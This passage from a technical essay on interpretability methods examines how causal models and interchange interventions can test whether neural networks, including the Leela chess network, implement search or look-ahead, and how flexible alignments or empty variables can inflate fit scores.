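Suppose we now delete 5 from node 3's set after the two-step stage. If we matched this set to the value of node 3 in the tree-shaped model, that model predicts that node 2 will lose its value too. But at the next merge, node 2 adds the sets of both 3 and 4, and the set for 4 still contains 5, so the network still goes to 2. We would have to delete 5 from both sets to change its choice. The tree-shaped model fails this test even though the network has searched the graph and found the right path.

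An alignment has to use the same groups for every input. We therefore cannot keep the tree by matching the value of 3 with both sets, because the sets we would need to combine depend on the graph.

A better model has one variable for each node at each layer, and each variable's value is a set. For 41 nodes and six layers, that is 246 variables, each with up to 2^41 (about 2.2 trillion) possible values. Merging these sets takes only a few steps, whereas the nine-move search tree described earlier has 349,525 positions with one small value each. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar saving: if only a path's length and its two ends matter, we can merge all paths that share them, which reduces an exponentially large tree search to a polynomial calculation.

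To delete a single node from a set, we need smaller variables. We can use a yes-or-no variable for whether one node can reach another at a given layer, which gives 41 × 41 × 6 = 10,086 variables. The list is still fixed and much shorter than the tree's.

Two problems remain for the networks that Saparov and colleagues trained. The edges appear in random order, so no token always holds the set for node 3. If we named each set by its token instead, we would have to copy the node's name along with its set. The networks also skip many possible merges, so a model that merges everything would overestimate their reach. An accurate model needs a rule for which merges happen, but the diagrams show the merges for only one input at a time.

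### Look-ahead in a chess network

The networks above learned tasks that researchers designed for study. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined only the network, which proposes a move in one pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and uses one token per square.

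Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected the strong network's choice of move but barely affected the weak one's. They then copied activity from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. They call this the third move, because they count the opponent's reply as the second. Copying activity into that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the squares not already expected to matter averaged 0.55.

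One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

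Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it weighs both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. The mechanism depends on the type of position, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's layers into simpler parts and also report that it reasons in parallel.

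The head in layer 12 may carry information to the first move's square directly from the fifth move's square, as well as from the third's. If so, one layer handles several depths of look-ahead at once, and a model with one level of the tree per layer would be wrong. A tree-shaped model also predicts that information about the fifth move has to pass through the value of the third. Intervening on the third move's square could test this.

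Even an accurate model of the look-ahead may not predict the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its activity after every layer to see which move it would choose there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the end. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. However, the late layers favoured safer moves. Changing the activity after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats led the network to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

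The same network estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move it chose. A coarse model in which the network picks the move with the highest value would therefore mispredict the network's move in nearly all of them, unless the model had another variable for the network's preference for safety.

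## Can a flexible causal model be shown to be wrong?

We could make the coarse model of the chess network fit by adding a variable for the network's preference for safety. In padded models, we also choose what copying an empty value does, and in dynamic causal models, we choose how to match variables between runs. Each of these choices makes it easier to fit a model to a network, but a good fit is evidence for the model only if a wrong model would probably have fitted worse.

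The alignment adds freedom to all three kinds of model. An experimenter rarely knows where a network holds the value of L, so a computer adjusts the alignment until interchange interventions give the results the model predicts. The computer is more likely to find an alignment that makes a wrong model fit if it can try more complicated ones.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that some alignment will nearly always work if it can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, an alignment map translates a layer's activity into new coordinates for the interchange intervention, then back again. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map rotates the coordinates, which was enough to reveal the XNOR circuit in a trained network. A non-linear map can rearrange the activity in any reversible way.

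According to the theorem, for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions, some map makes the network pass every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activity makes the network give that answer.
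- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that respect the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task on every unaltered input.

The planner example illustrates the proof. Suppose a network has memorised that it should go right on input A and left on input B, and never computes a value for L. Its activity still identifies the input, so a map can turn that activity into two coordinates, one for the value that a search would give L and one for everything else about the input. Copying the first coordinate from B to A produces the combination "L is worth 7, and everything else is as on A". No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any unused pattern of activity, including one that makes the network go left. The network then seems to have compared 7 with 5,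 but it went left only because the map selected that pattern.

The theorem covers algorithms that we can draw as graphs without loops, so it should apply to a padded model of search and to a dynamic causal model written out to some depth. With unrestricted maps, a hypothesis about a network that meets the other conditions can fail only if it gives wrong answers on unaltered inputs or needs more neurons or successive steps than the network has.

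The experiments tested whether a computer can find such maps in practice. On the equality task, linear maps matched the XNOR algorithm to a trained network much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy in every layer. They also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

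Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A text introduces Juana and Kristi, then begins a sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

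In a third experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained networks to use a particular algorithm. The task was to judge whether

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6).

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets separately. The other checks whether x3 = x4, and separately whether either of the other pairs matches. Both always give the same answer, as two searches that expand positions in different orders might. From the second layer on, linear maps gave a perfect score to the algorithm the network had learned. The other algorithm scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which one it was. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm each network had learned.

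### Many explanations of one small network

Even with simple alignments, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to try every group of neurons, without rotating any coordinates. They tested two algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

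They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves. They found 85 such parts. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. A planner has to handle far more inputs than XOR's four, which should rule out many alignments, but a padded model also has many more variables to locate in the network.

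Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. We may not need to choose between two models if they predict the same result for every intervention that interests us. But models that agree on every search we have tested can still make different predictions for deeper ones. For example, the recursive model and the two-level padded model both predict the right move on inputs A and B but differ on input C.

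### Explaining by predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They agree that if we allow every possible map, a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task. They see some practical value in this, because the map would let us control the network as if it were running the algorithm. But they argue that a true claim about implementation can still be a poor explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, rather than understand only a fixed set of inputs.

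Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs are alike when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the child's ability was narrower than using XNOR would imply. They also cite experiments on language models by Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied loop unrolling). In those experiments, variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

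*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* provides some support for this reply. When the researchers tested the 410-million-parameter model on names they hadn't used to fit the map, the non-linear map failed on random weights but still worked perfectly on the trained model. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

However, it matters how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The earlier test used new sentences with familiar names, and the models with random weights still scored 100%. Testing a planner on new positions might be no stricter if they lead to the same small search trees. Larger searches would be a stricter test and would also help rule out a stored table.

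### Different models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues combined several simple causal models of GPT-2 small, each covering one group of inputs, and measured what is lost by combining them. One of the available models is trivial. Its only inner variable is the final answer, so it always fits but explains nothing. They define a hypothesis's strength, which could also be called its coverage, as the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

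To form the groups, they try interchange interventions in both directions between every pair of inputs. They then add inputs to a group, starting with those whose interventions succeed with the most other inputs, as long as the group's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces coverage.

They reported the following for a Boolean logic task with 64 possible inputs.

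| Required accuracy | Coverage of single models | Coverage of combined models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

At the stricter threshold, combining models explains many more inputs. At 80%, every model covers every input, so the measure doesn't distinguish better hypotheses from worse ones.

For a planner, each group could contain the inputs on which it expands the same positions. All runs in a group would then have the same variables, and we could state coverage plainly, for example as "all searches up to three moves deep and none beyond". But the number of groups would grow very quickly with search depth. If a planner has two moves at each position and always expands the starting position, there are 4 possible search trees with a maximum depth of two, 25 with three, 676 with four and 458,329 with five. Many groups would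 contain only one input, so there would be no other input in the group to copy from.

The method also scores a model only on pairs of inputs within the same group, so it would never copy the score of LL from a run that examined LL into one that didn't. Predictions from different models of a varying search are most likely to differ on such interventions. Pîslar and colleagues also use the same interventions to form the groups and to score them, so a group may partly reflect which inputs happened to fit. Researchers could avoid this by using a search model's expansion rule to predict each input's group before any intervention.

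### How empty variables inflate a score

Padded models create a different problem, because most of their variables are empty on most inputs. Suppose that 95% of the interventions in a test copy a variable that is empty in both runs. The model predicts that these will change nothing, and nothing changes. If the model is right about only half of the other interventions, its interchange intervention accuracy is

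0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

More generally, if e is the share of interventions on variables that are empty in both runs, and a is the model's accuracy on the rest, the score is e + (1 − e)a. With e at 0.95, even a model that gets all the other interventions wrong scores 95%, and one that gets 90% of them right scores 99.5%.

For a large search tree, 95% is an underestimate. In the tree with 349,525 positions, a planner that expands 36 positions uses 145, counting the starting position and four more for each expansion. A randomly chosen position will be empty in both of two such runs more than 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore be wrong about every position the planner used and still score above 99.9%.

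The score of LL shows what each kind of intervention can test.

| LL in the base run | LL in the source run | Prediction of the padded model | What a correct prediction supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | No change | The units for LL are idle |
| Empty | In use | No change, unless we also expand L | LL has no effect until the planner expands L |
| In use | Empty | Depends on the convention for empty values | The convention |
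| In use | In use | Depends on the scores | The score of LL affects the choice as predicted |

The first row still tests the alignment. Units that count as empty can hold different numbers in different runs, and if copying those numbers from one run to another changes the choice, the alignment is wrong. But units that have nothing to do with the search would also pass this test.

An intervention on a variable in use can also be too easy a test. If R is worth 5, raising L from 7 to 8 should not change the choice, and it won't, even if the units we picked do nothing. In the experiment with two rival algorithms, the researchers chose interventions so that half should change the answer. Units with no effect then score 50%, however many variables the model has.

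### Tests that a wrong model would fail

The simplest remedy is to exclude variables that are empty in both runs from the main score and report them separately, as a check that their units are idle. About half of the remaining interventions should be ones that the causal model predicts will change the choice.

Each depth should also have its own score. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 98% of 800 interventions on positions one move ahead, 80% of 150 two moves ahead and 50% of 50 three moves ahead. Its overall score is 92.9%, even though it is wrong half the time at three moves ahead. The score at that depth also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 50 interventions. Deep positions come up less often, so an experimenter has to seek them out.

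A stricter test is to fit the alignment on small searches and then test it unchanged on larger ones. The hypothesis must then include a rule for where the network will hold positions that the small searches never reached. Such a rule could draw on the tree-climbing transformer, where each further step up the tree takes one more layer, or on the Sokoban network, where the same channels represent every square. If an alignment instead gives each position an unrelated location, fitting it on searches two moves deep doesn't show where to intervene for the third move.

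This test would also distinguish models that apply the same rule across levels from models that fit each level separately. A model that fails could still be right about small searches. For example, the Sokoban network's plans stopped growing after about 10 to 15 squares, although the rule for extending them worked well over shorter distances.

We can check the alignment method by repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights and on one trained to use a rival algorithm. If the causal model scores about as well on those networks, its score on the original is not evidence that the original network runs the search.

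### Measuring how wrong a model is

Few trained networks will match a simple model exactly, so we also need to know how large the errors are. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to simple models that are only approximately right. Its examples include the ideal gas law, which is useful although no real gas obeys it perfectly. Like exact abstraction, approximate abstraction compares the simple model's result with the translated result from the detailed model, but it measures how far apart the two are instead of requiring them to be equal.

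For a planner, the distance between the predicted and computed values can be more informative than the choice alone. Suppose the network chooses whichever of L and R has the higher value, and R is worth 5. If the model predicts 5.1 for L and the network computes 4.9, the model predicts the wrong choice, though its value is off by only 0.2. If the model predicts 7 and the network computes 20, the model predicts the right choice, but its value is off by 13.

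Beckers and colleagues also attach a list of allowed interventions to each model, because some interventions may make no sense. They doubt, for instance, that we can change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. The list for a padded model could likewise exclude setting the value of a position that the rules of the game make impossible. An experimenter should write this list before the test, because otherwise they could use it to discard failures.

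Some measures average the errors from many interventions, and others take the worst case. In the example with a score of 97.5%, the average error is 2.5%, but in the worst case the model's prediction is completely wrong. Empty variables can't mask errors in a worst-case measure, but a single unusual input could make a useful model look worthless.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known correct high-level explanations. They also made faulty versions, by changing either the system or the explanation, to test which measures could detect the faults. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if the interventions also covered the parts of the system that the explanation ignores.

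Their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error, passed every test. It samples interventions on the simple model, makes matching interventions on the detailed system and combines the differences, for example by averaging them. It can compare inner variables as well as the output, whereas interchange intervention accuracy checks only the output. This would help with input A, where expanding L raises its value from 3 to 4 but leaves the choice unchanged. On some systems the error stabilized after as few as 30 sampled interventions, but 30 might be far too few for a padded model. If each intervention has a 95% chance of involving variables that are empty in both runs, there is a 21% chance that all 30 do.

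A coarse model can fail a test of the leftover parts even if everything it includes is correct. It leaves out the score of LL, but changing that score inside a planner can change the value of L and therefore the choice. A fairer test would hold the values of L and R fixed while changing the leftover units. If the choice still changed, the network must be using something besides those values, such as the chess network's preference for safety.

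Méloux and colleagues built the alignments for their benchmark by hand, so their results don't show whether the new measure would detect a wrong model that fits only because a computer found a complicated enough alignment.
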